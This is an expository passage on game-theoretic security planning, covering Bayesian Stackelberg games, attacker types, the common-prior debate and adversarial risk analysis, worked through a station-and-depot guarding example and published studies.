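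Computer scientists call a game in which one side commits and one of several possible opponents replies a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) defines the game so that the first mover may also commit to probabilities, such as how often a patrol visits each site. For each type, the possible commitments then divide into regions within which that type's best attack stays the same. Overlaying the regions of all the types gives cells in which no type changes its target. Inside a cell, the expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so the best commitment there is easy to find. But there can be many cells, because ten targets and six types allow up to a million combinations of replies.

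*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the same form to a virtual power plant, a collection of small generators and batteries that software runs as a single station. The defender does not know the attacker's profile, so she assigns a probability to each possible profile and updates these probabilities as her detectors report.

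### A publicity-seeker at the station

So far, the attacker in the station and depot example wants to do lasting damage. Suppose that with probability $p$ he is instead a publicity-seeker, who values a successful strike at 100 on the station and 20 on the depot, whatever the defender repairs afterwards. If the guard is at the station, the publicity-seeker expects $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ from striking the station and $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ from striking the depot. If the guard is at the depot, he expects 80 and 4. He strikes the station either way.

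| Guard at | Damage-seeker strikes | Loss | Publicity-seeker strikes | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Depot | 64 | Station | 8 | $64 - 56p$ |
| Depot | Station | 32 | Station | 32 | 32 |

The defender should guard the station when $64 - 56p < 32$, or when $p$ is above $4/7$ (about 0.57). She does not need to know $p$ exactly. If her advisers disagree about whether it is 0.65 or 0.9, she should guard the station either way.

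At $p = 0.5$ she guards the depot and expects to lose 32. If she could learn the type first, she would guard the depot against a damage-seeker and lose 32, and guard the station against a publicity-seeker and lose 8, for an average of 20. Knowing the type is therefore worth 12. For other values of $p$, it is worth $24p$ below the threshold and $32(1-p)$ above it. This value peaks at about 13.7 at the threshold, where guarding either site gives the same expected loss.

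An informant who is sometimes wrong is worth less, and may be worth nothing. At $p = 0.5$, suppose he identifies either type correctly 80 percent of the time. When he reports a publicity-seeker, the defender moves the guard to the station and expects to lose 19.2. Otherwise she leaves the guard at the depot and expects to lose 32. Her average expected loss is 25.6, so the informant is worth 6.4. If he were right only 55 percent of the time, she would guard the depot whatever he reported, so his reports would be worth nothing.

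A worst-case planner guards the depot whatever $p$ is, so she makes the same choice as a Bayesian defender below the threshold. At $p = 0.9$, her expected loss is 32, compared with 13.6 for the Bayesian choice. But she does not use $p$, so a wrong estimate of it cannot affect her choice. A Bayesian defender who believes that $p$ is 0.8 when it is really 0.2 guards the station and has an expected loss of 52.8.

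The attacker may also be a capable type who can hit both sites, causing a loss of 72 if the guard is at the station and 48 if the guard is at the depot. If this type has probability $z$ and the damage-seeker has probability $x$, the defender should guard the station only when the probability of the publicity-seeker is more than $z + \tfrac{4}{3}x$.

### When the attacker's values could be almost anything

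A list of two or three types assumes that the defender knows fairly well what each type wants. In *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), she knows much less, having only a probability distribution over the attacker's private value $a_i$ for each site $i$. She divides money among the sites, and spending on site $i$ lowers $p_i$, the chance that an attack there succeeds, with diminishing returns. The attacker sees how she has divided the money and strikes the site where $a_i p_i$ is highest. The game ends with his attack, so it has only two moves.

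With two sites, the defender expects a strike on site 1 with the probability that $a_1 p_1$ exceeds $a_2 p_2$. The sites' average values to the attacker can be a poor guide to this probability. Suppose he values the depot at 50, and values the station at 10 with probability 0.9 and at 1,000 with probability 0.1. The station's average value is 109, more than twice the depot's, but if the sites are equally protected, he strikes the depot with probability 0.9.

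In this model, the defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even when she could make it safer for free, because the extra safety would push the attacker towards a site where he would hurt her more. The station and the depot show this if the defender can tell the guard how careful to be. With a careful guard at the depot, the damage-seeker expects 16 there and 24 at the station, so he attacks the station and she loses 32. If she lets an attack's chance of success at the depot rise from 0.2 to 0.31, he expects 24.8 there and switches. She then loses 24.8 instead of 32, without spending anything.

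Bier (2005), in a draft report also called *Choosing What to Protect*, drew the policy conclusions for the US Department of Homeland Security, which partly funded the work. At the time, Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the department's preparedness grants, and a programme for the highest-risk cities had grown from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier argued that spending too much on minor targets is harmful as well as wasteful, because it makes an attack on a major target more likely. Owners who each protect their own site without coordinating also spend more in total than a single owner of all the sites would, because some of each owner's spending only raises the chance that the attacker chooses another site.

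Bier found that a defender with $N$ sites that look identical to her should protect none of them if $N$ is large enough, because each has a $1/N$ chance of being the target while the cost of protecting it stays about the same. This assumes that money spent at one site does nothing for the others, so Bier recommended measures that cover every site at once, such as better intelligence or anything else that makes attacking more costly. Raising the attacker's cost can either increase or decrease how much the defender should spend on protection. If he gives up little by attacking, raising his cost makes protection more worthwhile, since it can now deter him. If he gives up a lot, he is unlikely to attack, and the defender can spend less. Bier suggested that the attacks of September 2001 showed that al-Qaeda gave up less by attacking than Americans had supposed, which would explain the rise in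 spending afterwards.

Hausken (2014), in a paper also called *Choosing what to protect*, objected that Bier and colleagues ignore the attacker's effort. In Hausken's version, the chance of success depends on what both sides commit to a target, and the attacker has his own resources and a different unit cost at each target.

*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) returns to private values that vary continuously, again with two moves. In a Blotto game, opponents divide their forces among several battlefields. Here the defender divides hers first, and the attacker sees the division. When she defends both sites in equilibrium, he is more likely to attack the one where she expects to lose less.

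That may look odd, but a short calculation shows why it happens, at least when each extra unit of money cuts the chance of success by the same percentage at either site. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be her expected losses if he strikes site 1 or site 2, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ the probabilities that he does. Moving a little money from site 2 to site 1 lowers $L_1$ and raises $L_2$ by the same percentage $k$. It also lowers $P_1$ by some amount $m$ and raises $P_2$ by the same amount. At the best division these effects cancel, so

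$$k\,(P_2 L_2 - P_1 L_1) = m\,(L_1 - L_2).$$

If $L_1$ is the larger loss, the right-hand side is positive, so $P_2 L_2$ exceeds $P_1 L_1$. This requires $P_2 > P_1$, which means the defender has spent her money partly to influence the attacker's choice.

The defender has less scope to steer an attacker whose values are known. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) starts with an attacker who wants to maximize the defender's expected loss. The defender does best to equalize the expected losses at the two sites if her budget allows it. If her budget is $R$, successful attacks on the two sites cause losses of 1 and $A$, and the chance of success at each site falls exponentially with spending there, she spends $(R - \ln A)/2$ on the first site.

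### Attackers who do not optimise

All the attacker types so far observe the defences and choose well, given what they want. Real attackers may have picked a target long before, or may not look at the defences. *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information*, by Nikoofal and Gümüs, compares two kinds of attacker. A strategic attacker values the targets as the defender does and responds to her spending. A nonstrategic attacker goes for his favourite target however well she protects it, but adjusts how hard he tries. The game has two moves, and Harsanyi types represent both whether the attacker is strategic and which target he prefers.

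The probability of damage at a target is $1 - e^{-\lambda A/D}$, where $D$ is the defender's spending there, $A$ is the attacker's effort and $\lambda$ is the effectiveness of attacks. A strategic attacker who values the target at $v$ chooses his effort to maximise $v(1 - e^{-\lambda A/D}) - A$. At his best effort, expected damage is $v - D/\lambda$. Each extra unit of spending therefore reduces expected damage by $1/\lambda$ until $D$ reaches $\lambda v$, when he stops attacking.

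Against a strategic attacker, the defender reduces the damage at her most valuable targets to the same level, so that none stands out. Against a nonstrategic attacker whose favourite target she knows, she spends as much as is useful on that target. If she does not know his favourite, she ranks targets by value multiplied by the probability that he prefers them. These plans are so different that the defender does much worse if she uses the wrong one. In numerical runs with two targets and even odds, knowing whether the attacker was strategic was generally worth more than knowing which target he preferred. The gap narrowed when attacks were more effective or when one target was worth far more than the other.

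This ranking arises partly because the strategic attacker shares the defender's values, so learning his preferences can never help her, and he accounts for half the probability in those runs. An extension allows a strategic attacker whose ranking is the opposite of the defender's, but the published comparison of the two kinds of information does not include him.

The station example also suggests that whether an attacker has odd aims or reasons poorly matters less to the defender than it may seem. The publicity-seeker calculates perfectly but behaves just like an attacker who never looks at the guard. The defender could tell them apart only by protecting the station so much better that the chance of success there fell below 0.16, at which point only the publicity-seeker would move to the depot.

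Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, asked whether it is worse for the defender to treat a nonstrategic attacker as strategic or the reverse. They used data on 47 American urban areas, including the \$675 million in security grants that the government gave these areas in 2004 and estimates of expected property loss from \$413 million for New York to \$0.2 million for Fresno. In their game, which also has two moves, the attacker responds to the defences with some probability and otherwise strikes according to fixed odds that the defender knows.

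In one of their cases, each million dollars cuts the chance of a successful attack by about 1 percent, and a nonstrategic attacker picks New York or Chicago with equal odds. A planner who is sure that the attacker is nonstrategic gives about \$400 million to New York and \$273 million to Chicago, and expects to lose \$7.5 million. A planner who is sure that he is strategic spreads the money over six cities and expects to lose about \$20.9 million whichever one he attacks. If the first planner is wrong, the attacker strikes undefended San Francisco and the loss is \$57 million, which is \$36.1 million more than under the second plan. If the second planner is wrong, she loses \$13.4 million more than under the first plan. The two plans have equal expected losses when the probability of a nonstrategic attacker is $36.1/(36.1 + 13.4)$, or 0.73. Below that, planning for a strategic attacker is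 the better of the two plans.

In the main runs the threshold was never lower than 0.73, and with budgets from nothing to \$2 billion it stayed above 0.58, although Shan and Zhuang acknowledge that it can fall below one half in extreme cases. Because their strategic attacker does whatever hurts the defender most, this is decent evidence, though weaker than it looks, that worst-case planning is a good default even for a defender who cares about average losses. In most of the main runs the nonstrategic attacker strikes only the one, two or five most valuable cities, which the plan for a strategic attacker protects anyway. In the rest he is equally likely to strike any of the 47 cities, and both plans lead to the same expected loss. The attacker types also don't include a strategic attacker with goals other than hurting the defender most.

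In a quantal response model, a player picks better options more often but not always. If $U(a)$ is the attacker's expected gain from attack $a$, the common "logit" version makes the probability of $a$ proportional to $e^{\lambda U(a)}$. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how carefully he chooses: at zero he picks at random, and as it grows he approaches the perfect optimiser. Azim and Abdallah analyse a defender who errs in this way and leave the erring attacker to later work, but he is easy to add to the station and depot example. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and the guard at the station, the damage-seeker strikes the depot 95 percent of the time because the difference in gain is large, and the defender's losses fall from 64 to about 61. With the guard at the depot, the difference is small, so he strikes the station only 60 percent of the time, and her losses fall from 32 to about 26. If the publicity-seeker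 still always picks his best option, the threshold for moving the guard rises only from 0.57 to 0.60.

### What a second defence would add

The models of Bier and colleagues, Nikoofal and Gümüs, and Shan and Zhuang all end with the attack, as does the sequential Blotto game. To add recovery, an analyst would first replace the defender's loss at each site with her loss after the best available repair. In Shan and Zhuang's model, the analyst would then rank cities by the loss remaining after repair, which might change their order.

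The attacker's values need changing too, but only for some types. A damage-seeker values a site less if the defender can repair it, while a publicity-seeker values it the same. If the defender repairs the station after a strike, the strike is worth 30 to the damage-seeker but costs the defender 40, because she also pays for the repair. A model in which both sides put the same value on every target therefore no longer fits.

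In some games, the attacker's type matters only because the defender can repair. If the defender in the example could not repair, she would lose $64 - 44p$ by guarding the station and 80 by guarding the depot. She would guard the station for every $p$ and gain nothing by learning the type. The threshold at $4/7$ therefore depends on her ability to rebuild the station.

### Would enemies share a prior?

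Critics attack the common prior more often than any other part of the theory. The attacker and defender have no obvious way to agree on the probability that the attacker is a publicity-seeker, let alone to know that they agree. Rios and Rios Insua raised this objection about counterterrorism, and *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) applies it to computer security. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks more broadly why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their prior probabilities.

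The main reply is that a common prior keeps the two sides' reasoning consistent, because their beliefs then differ only when they have seen different things. Without one, the defender might plan against an attacker who expects her to do something she would never do, and the analyst would have no principled way to say what either should expect. Harsanyi's lottery prevents this by giving both sides the same prior, which also ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

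Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, offers a more technical defence of the common-prior assumption. For any finite model in which the players may have different priors but agree on which states of the world are possible, and any finite number of levels of belief about belief, there is another finite model with a common prior in which those levels are exactly the same. So nobody could refute the assumption by asking each side what it thinks the other thinks, to any finite depth. This helps the theory more than the practitioner, because the matching model may be quite different from the one she started with, and the simple priors in security studies, with a handful of types and a probability for each, imply a great deal about what everyone believes. The result also does not cover enemies who disagree about what is possible, as when an attacker has a method that the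 defender has never imagined.

How much the objection matters depends on the game. In the station example, the attacker never uses $p$. He can see the guard, and he knows that the defender will repair the station because repairing is cheaper for her. Only the defender needs a probability, and the attacker does not need to agree with it. He would need to know her $p$ if she hid the guard, because he would then have to guess whether it was above $4/7$. He would also need to know it if her recovery depended on who she thought he was. Even in the simple game, she must accurately predict how each type would choose, and he must accurately predict how she would recover. Those assumptions are demanding too, and agreeing on $p$ would not satisfy them.

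Some theorists have proposed Bayesian games without a common prior, but according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), these have not been widely adopted. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, instead use robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that still works if the estimates of the attacker's aims are wrong. Adversarial risk analysis still uses probabilities, but treats them as the defender's own and uses them to forecast what the attacker will do.

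## How can the defender forecast the attack without assuming shared beliefs?

In adversarial risk analysis, an analyst advises only the defender, using her probabilities and treating the attacker's choice as uncertain. For each first defence she is considering, the defender estimates the odds of each attack by solving the attacker's decision problem many times, with different guesses about what he wants and believes. For the 2006 assessment of biological attacks, by contrast, experts guessed the odds directly.

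### The attack as a chance event

Rios and Rios Insua set out the method for the three-move game. The defender's last move is the same as when nothing is hidden, so she can still calculate her expected utility $\psi_D(d_1, a)$ for every pair of defence and attack. But she can no longer calculate the attacker's reply $a^*(d_1)$. In its place she uses a probability $p_D(a \mid d_1)$ for each attack he might make after seeing $d_1$. These probabilities are her predictive attack distribution. The value of a first defence is an average over the attacks it might provoke, and she picks the defence with the highest average:

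$$\psi_D(d_1) = \int \psi_D(d_1, a)\, p_D(a \mid d_1)\, da, \qquad d_1^* = \arg\max_{d_1} \psi_D(d_1).$$

To find $p_D(a \mid d_1)$, she looks at the game from his position. His choice depends on his utility $u_A(a, s, d_2)$, his probabilities for the outcome $p_A(s \mid d_1, a)$, and his probabilities for her response $p_A(d_2 \mid d_1, a, s)$. She knows none of these for certain, so she puts a probability distribution $F$ over all three together. One draw from $F$ is a complete attacker with definite aims and beliefs. Capital letters mark the quantities that vary from draw to draw. Each drawn attacker averages first over her responses, then over the outcomes, and takes the best attack:

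$$\Psi_A(d_1, a, s) = \int U_A(a, s, d_2)\, P_A(d_2 \mid d_1, a, s)\, dd_2,$$

$$\Psi_A(d_1, a) = \int \Psi_A(d_1, a, s)\, P_A(s \mid d_1, a)\, ds, \qquad A^*(d_1) = \arg\max_a \Psi_A(d_1, a).$$

Her forecast is the probability that a drawn attacker prefers $a$, which is $p_D(a \mid d_1) = \Pr\big(A^*(d_1) = a\big)$. She can rarely calculate this exactly, so she estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and counting:

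1. Draw a utility function, a set of success probabilities and a set of response probabilities from $F$.
2. For each first defence, calculate this attacker's expected utility from every attack.
3. Record his best attack against each first defence.
4. Repeat $n$ times. The estimate of $p_D(a \mid d_1)$ is the share of draws in which $a$ was the best attack on $d_1$.

Sevillano and colleagues used the method to advise a shipowner on piracy off Somalia.

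### An attacker with mixed motives

In the station and depot example, the attacker was either a damage-seeker or a publicity-seeker. Suppose now that he can put any weight $w$ from 0 to 1 on publicity, so that he is the damage-seeker at $w = 0$ and the publicity-seeker at $w = 1$. The defender doesn't know $w$ and treats every value as equally likely. A successful strike is worth $30 + 70w$ to him at the station and $80 - 60w$ at the depot. His chance of success is still 0.2 at the guarded site and 0.8 at the other, and he knows that the defender will repair the station.

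Four draws show how the counting works.

| Draw of $w$ | Guard at station: gain from station, depot | He strikes | Guard at depot: gain from station, depot | He strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.4, 59.2 | Depot | 29.6, 14.8 | Station |
| 0.40 | 11.6, 44.8 | Depot | 46.4, 11.2 | Station |
| 0.70 | 15.8, 30.4 | Depot | 63.2, 7.6 | Station |
| 0.95 | 19.3, 18.4 | Station | 77.2, 4.6 | Station |

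From these draws she would estimate a 25 percent chance of a strike on the station when she guards it. That is far too high, and in this case she can calculate the true figure. If she guards the station, he strikes it only if $0.2(30 + 70w) > 0.8(80 - 60w)$, which means $w > 29/31$. The chance of that is $2/31$, or about 0.065. She loses 8 from a strike on the guarded station and 64 from one on the unguarded depot, so her expected loss is $64 - 56 \times 2/31$, or about 60.4. If she guards the depot, he strikes the station whatever $w$ is and her expected loss is 32, so she guards the depot.

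With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the 0.065 estimate is about 0.008. An error of that size changes the expected loss by less than half a unit, far less than the gap of 28.

The spread of $w$ matters as well as its average. If the defender replaced these attackers with one average attacker, at $w = 0.5$, she would be certain of a strike on the depot and expect to lose 64 by guarding the station. With two types at even odds, the average weight is also 0.5, but she would expect to lose only 36. Guarding the station becomes the better choice only if she puts more than $4/7$ probability on $w$ being above 0.935, meaning the attacker cares about almost nothing except publicity.

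Here the average attacker leads to the same choice as the full range of attackers, but this is not so in a computer-security example from *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019). A company chooses one of ten security protocols, and a hacker sees it and decides whether to attack. A successful attack destroys a business worth €7 million. Level 8 costs €0.45 million and gives the hacker a 5 percent chance of success. Level 9 costs €0.5 million and gives him a 1 percent chance. At the company's best guess about his appetite for risk, a coefficient of 1, level 8 is just enough to deter him, so it is the best choice. But if the coefficient could be anything from 0 to 2, more than two in five of the possible attackers would attack level 8, because an attacker who accepts the 5 percent figure does so when his coefficient is above about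 1.15. Level 9 deters many more of them and becomes the best choice. When Ekin and colleagues varied the attacker's preferences and beliefs 10,000 times and solved the ordinary game each time, level 8 was best in only 25 percent of cases, and level 9 in 42 percent.

This method's calculations are similar to those of a Bayesian game. Banks and colleagues show that both methods lead to the same defence in the two-move game. Each draw from $F$ can be treated as a type, and $F$ as the prior. The methods also agree when there is a third move, if every attacker in $F$ correctly forecasts the recovery. But the defender may also include attackers who forecast it wrongly, which an equilibrium does not allow.

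### What he thinks she will do

Suppose that the attacker thinks the defender will repair the station with probability $r$. To an attacker with weight $w$, a successful strike there is then worth $100 - 70r(1 - w)$, because the repair spoils only the part of his gain that comes from lasting damage. With the guard at the station, he strikes it when

$$w > \frac{44 + 14r}{48 + 14r}.$$

The chance of this is 0.083 if he is sure she won't repair and 0.065 if he is sure she will. With the guard at the depot, he strikes the station for every $w$ and every $r$. His opinion of her repair plans therefore matters very little here. Whatever distribution she puts on $r$, she loses between 59.3 and 60.4 by guarding the station and 32 by guarding the depot.

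When the attacker's forecast of the defender's repairs affects his choice, she has to model how he makes that forecast. He would presumably estimate what repairs are worth to her, so she needs a probability distribution over his beliefs about her utility. In the simple three-move game she needs no further levels of reasoning, because her last move does not depend on any forecast of him.

If the attacker cannot see the defender's first defence, he has to guess what she will do, which depends on what she thinks he will do, and so on. The same regress arises if she keeps other secrets that he must infer from her visible moves. Harsanyi ended it with a common prior. Rios and Rios Insua instead have the defender model as many levels as she knows something about, then assign a probability directly at the next level. If she knows nothing about that level, she uses a noninformative distribution,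 which spreads the probability evenly over the possibilities.

Their example is the choice of whether to put undercover marshals on American flights, where hijackers cannot see what the government has decided. The government thinks a would-be hijacker is Class I with probability 0.8, and that a Class I hijacker would analyse the government's decision. It has some idea of what this hijacker thinks its utilities and probabilities are, but no idea what he thinks it expects him to do, so for that it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It cannot model how a Class II hijacker would reason, so it assumes he puts the chance of marshals at about 75 percent. Simulating 10,000 hijackers of each class gives a probability of attack of 0.84 for Class I and 0.39 for Class II, or 0.75 overall. On a scale of 0 to 100, using marshals has an expected utility of 74.0 and not using them 45.9.

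This answer rests partly on a noninformative distribution, which represents ignorance, and Rios and Rios Insua require a sensitivity test of the whole analysis before anyone acts on it. If the recommendation changes when that distribution changes, the decision depends on an assumption made in ignorance, and the defender needs more intelligence first. The recommendation to use marshals passes easily. With an attack probability of $p$, using marshals is worth $80 - 8p$ and not using them $100 - 72p$, so marshals are the better choice whenever $p$ is above 0.31. The noninformative distribution affects the forecast only through how strongly a Class I hijacker expects marshals. In the example, a hijacker certain of meeting them would still attack about 60 percent of the time, which keeps $p$ above 0.55.

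The defender's decision can depend on which distribution she chooses for $r$. In the station and depot example, suppose the attacker is certainly a damage-seeker and attacks only if he expects to cause more than 30 units of damage. The defender has one guard at the depot and can hire another for 20, which would deter him completely. With one guard, he strikes the station only if $0.8(100 - 70r) > 30$, which means $r < 0.893$. If she spreads $r$ evenly between 0 and 1, she forecasts an attack with probability 0.893, expects to lose 28.6, and hires the second guard. If she spreads it evenly between 0.8 and 1, the probability falls to 0.46 and the expected loss to 14.9, so she does not hire. Both distributions are defensible, so she should find out what he knows about her repair crews before deciding.

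How many levels of reasoning the defender should model depends partly on how people actually reason. In psychological and economic research on "level-$k$" thinking, a level-0 player does not reason about the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. An alternative to modelling levels is the mirror equilibrium, which requires the defender's model of the attacker's reasoning to be consistent with the attacker's model of hers. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a study of convoys choosing routes through a city during an insurgency, suggests this approach for opponents who also lack full information and learn as they go. In the paper's own, simpler model, the traveller has a prior over the type of opponent she faces and gains a clear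 advantage from using adversarial risk analysis.

### Can a player put probabilities on an opponent's choice?

Assigning one's own probabilities to an opponent's play is an older idea than this method, and it was contentious from the start. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probability as a person's degree of belief. On that view, a player can have beliefs about an opponent's actions just as she can about tomorrow's weather, and she should choose whatever is best given those beliefs. They thought the search for "solution concepts" such as equilibrium had blurred the difference between advising players and describing how people actually play.

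Harsanyi's reply in the same issue of *Management Science*, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), argued that solution concepts express what it means to act rationally when everyone expects everyone else to do so. Rejecting them therefore discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In his view, a player should derive the opponent's behaviour from the opponent's rationality instead of starting from a probability that might contradict it. Harsanyi thought the theory helps players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt each other's rationality.

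The station and depot example gives some support to both sides. If the guard is at the depot, every attacker from pure damage-seeker to pure publicity-seeker gains at least 24 from the station and at most 16 from the depot, so none of them would strike the depot. An expert who puts the chance of a depot strike at 30 percent has ignored exactly the kind of information Harsanyi meant. If the guard is at the station, a few attackers strike the station and most strike the depot, and reasoning about rationality can't settle the proportions without a probability for $w$. Kadane and Larkey could fairly say that the defender needs her own beliefs in any case.

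The argument continued in the journal the following year, when *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* described the two approaches as "virtually first cousins" that nonetheless differed in substance. Banks and colleagues add that the early Bayesian work on games gave no procedure for finding the probabilities, and they present adversarial risk analysis as that procedure. Adversarial risk analysis still uses the opponent's rationality. If an attack's best possible value to the attacker is below another's worst possible value, it gets a probability of zero, as the depot does when the guard stands there. They also show that if the defender gives every attack a nonzero probability, she will never choose a dominated defence, meaning one that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse.

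I think this answers half of the objection well. Harsanyi's players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The simulated attacker is also rational, but the defender need not assume that he expects her to be. When she spreads $r$ evenly between 0 and 1, she includes attackers who think she might leave the station in ruins, although repairing it is much cheaper for her. An attacker who knew her costs would expect her to repair it. An attacker who had never seen her accounts might not, and an equilibrium model would wrongly assume that he knew them. The dispute therefore depends on what this attacker is likely to know about her, which intelligence officers are better placed to judge than theorists.

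### What the defender has to supply

Deriving the attack from a model of the attacker takes more judgements than forecasting it directly. Banks and colleagues count the judgements for a game in which both sides move at once. A defender who forecasts the attack directly needs three: her own utilities, her probabilities for the outcomes and her probabilities for the attacker's action. If she derives his action from a model in which he forecasts hers, she needs five, or seven if she adds another level of reasoning to the model.

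Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, reply that the extra questions are easier to answer. In their simplest case, a defender decides whether to protect a single site and an attacker decides whether to attack it. For the attacker, a failed attack has utility 0, a successful one has utility 1, and not attacking has a utility $u$ between the two. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is greater than $u$. The defender therefore needs a distribution for $u$ and another for the attacker's estimate of his chance of success.

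In the example, the probability that $u$ is below $x$ is $1 - (1 - x)^2$. The attacker's estimate of his chance of success is uniform between 0.5 and 1 if the defender leaves the site unprotected, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if she protects it. Averaging the formula over those ranges gives a 92 percent chance of attack without protection and 43 percent with it. An expert estimating those two probabilities directly would have to weigh the attacker's costs, gains and confidence all at once.

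They also claim that the derived forecasts are more precise, but their evidence for this is weak. Their benchmark is an expert who knows only that an attack is more likely on an unprotected site, so that any pair of probabilities in that order is equally plausible. The variance of each probability is then 1/18, or about 0.056. With equally vague distributions for $u$ and the chances of success, the derived forecast has a variance of about 0.000022. But with those inputs the forecast for the unprotected site is always two thirds, apart from simulation error, and estimating a probability of two thirds from 10,000 draws gives a variance of $(2/3 \times 1/3)/10{,}000$, which is 0.000022. The reported variance therefore reflects only simulation noise. It would shrink with more draws, and it would be just as small if the inputs were badly wrong.

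The better argument for splitting the forecast into parts is that it makes forecasting easier. Ríos Insua and colleagues planned behavioural experiments to test this. Splitting the forecast also lets a defender ask the right person about each part, such as an engineer about the chances of success and a regional specialist about the attacker's aims.

The defender can build these distributions in several ways. If she thinks the attacker is about as well informed as she is, she can centre the distribution for his estimate of an attack's chance of success on her own estimate and add some spread. An estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with parameters 12 and 3. If attackers then succeed in five of ten attempts, she adds the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second, which gives 17 and 8 and lowers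 the mean to 0.68. To model his aims, experts can rank the targets as they think he would, and a method by Wang and Bier finds weights on his possible motives that reproduce the rankings.

### Attackers who do not maximise

So far, every sampled attacker picks the attack with the highest expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua support this assumption with research showing that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they have a good chance of doing significant damage. They add that the analyst could use a different rule for how the attacker chooses without changing the rest of the method.

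They are less willing to accept a shortcut by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility, because a maximiser would take the best attack every time. Another problem is that the forecast depends on where the utility scale starts. With the guard at the depot, the damage-seeker expects 24 from the station and 16 from the depot, so the shortcut gives the station a probability of 0.6. Adding 100 to both figures leaves his preferences unchanged but lowers that probability to 0.52.

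Banks and colleagues prefer to mix several kinds of attacker. A defender might believe there is a one in three chance that the attacker is looking for an equilibrium, one in three that he does not reason about her at all, and one in three that he reasons one step ahead. She simulates each kind and averages the forecasts. In the station and depot example, suppose that with probability $m$ the attacker is fixated on the station and otherwise has a weight $w$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She should guard the station only if $m$ is above 0.54, so she should still guard the depot even if she has considerable doubt about whether he calculates at all.

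### How the computing grows

The station example has two defences and two attacks. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, shows what happens as a two-move game grows. Each side divides its forces among $T$ targets in steps of a tenth, which gives $|D|$ possible defences and $|A|$ possible attacks. With $n$ simulated attackers and ten levels of success at each target, an exact solution takes

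$$|D| \times |A| \times (1 + n) \times 10^T$$

computations. El-Amine sets $n$ at $10^T$, because there are more unknown values to draw when there are more targets. With two targets, each side has 11 options and the total is about 1.2 million. With five, each side has 1,001 options and the total is about 10 quadrillion. In practice the full calculation took 26 minutes for two targets and was out of reach for three.

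El-Amine's remedy is an algorithm that divides the simulated trials unevenly. It gives every defence a few trials, then gives most of the rest to the defences that look best and are hardest to tell apart. It divides trials among each simulated attacker's options in the same way. The algorithm found the true best defence in all four sizes of game. With five targets it took 44 hours, while a benchmark that exploited special features of the example took 43 days. With three targets the benchmark was faster, taking 9 minutes while the algorithm took 24.

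Ekin and colleagues go further and avoid trying every option. Ordinary simulation of a two-move game requires $|D| \times [\,n(|A|\,Q + 2) + 2P\,]$ random samples, where $Q$ and $P$ are the numbers of outcomes sampled to estimate the attacker's and the defender's expected utilities. With 40 defences, 31 attacks, 1,000 simulated attackers, $Q = 100$ and $P = 1{,}000$, it needs about 124 million samples. Their alternative, augmented probability simulation, takes a random walk through the defences. At each step, the computer proposes a new defence, simulates an attacker's reply and an outcome, and compares the defender's utility with its value at the walk's current position. If the new utility is higher, the walk moves to the new defence. If it is lower, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the new utility divided by the current one.

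In the long run the walk visits each defence in proportion to its expected utility, so the one it visits most is the best. This requires utilities above zero. In the station and depot example, let the defender's utility be 100 minus her loss. Her expected utility is then 39.6 if she guards the station and 68 if she guards the depot, and the walk spends about 63 percent of its time with the guard at the depot. Simulating several outcomes at each step and multiplying the ratios increases the share of time spent on the better defence. With five outcomes, it rises to 94 percent.

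A second walk of the same kind finds each simulated attacker's best reply. With $N$ steps in the defender's walk and $M$ in the attacker's, the method takes $N(2M + 5) + 2M + 4$ samples, or about 2 million if 1,000 steps are enough for each walk. This formula doesn't depend on the number of options, although a harder problem may need longer walks.

Whether the random walk saves time depends on the precision required. In a test game, each side chose what share of its resources to commit, and the attacker's preferences were known. When the shares varied in steps of a tenth, ordinary simulation took 0.007 seconds and the random walk took 0.24. With steps of a hundredth, ordinary simulation took 13.5 seconds and the random walk took 2.5. With steps of a thousandth, ordinary simulation could not produce a stable answer even with 10 million samples.

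Ekin and colleagues then applied the random walk to a company that buys protection against a competitor who may flood its website with traffic for up to 30 days. The company can choose among 40 levels of protection. With no protection, it forecasts an attack of the full 30 days, and a subscription of 5 gigabits per second hardly changes that. At 10, the forecast splits between long and short attacks, because small changes in the assumptions about the attacker change his best choice. At 15, every simulated attacker gives up, so the best plan is to buy 15.

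These results are all for two-move games. A third move adds work in step 2 of the simulation, because each simulated attacker must also average over the defender's responses he thinks possible. If he considers 20 responses after each outcome, that part of the calculation grows up to twentyfold, but it does not grow if he expects one definite response.

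## What does such a forecast recommend for a ship facing pirates?

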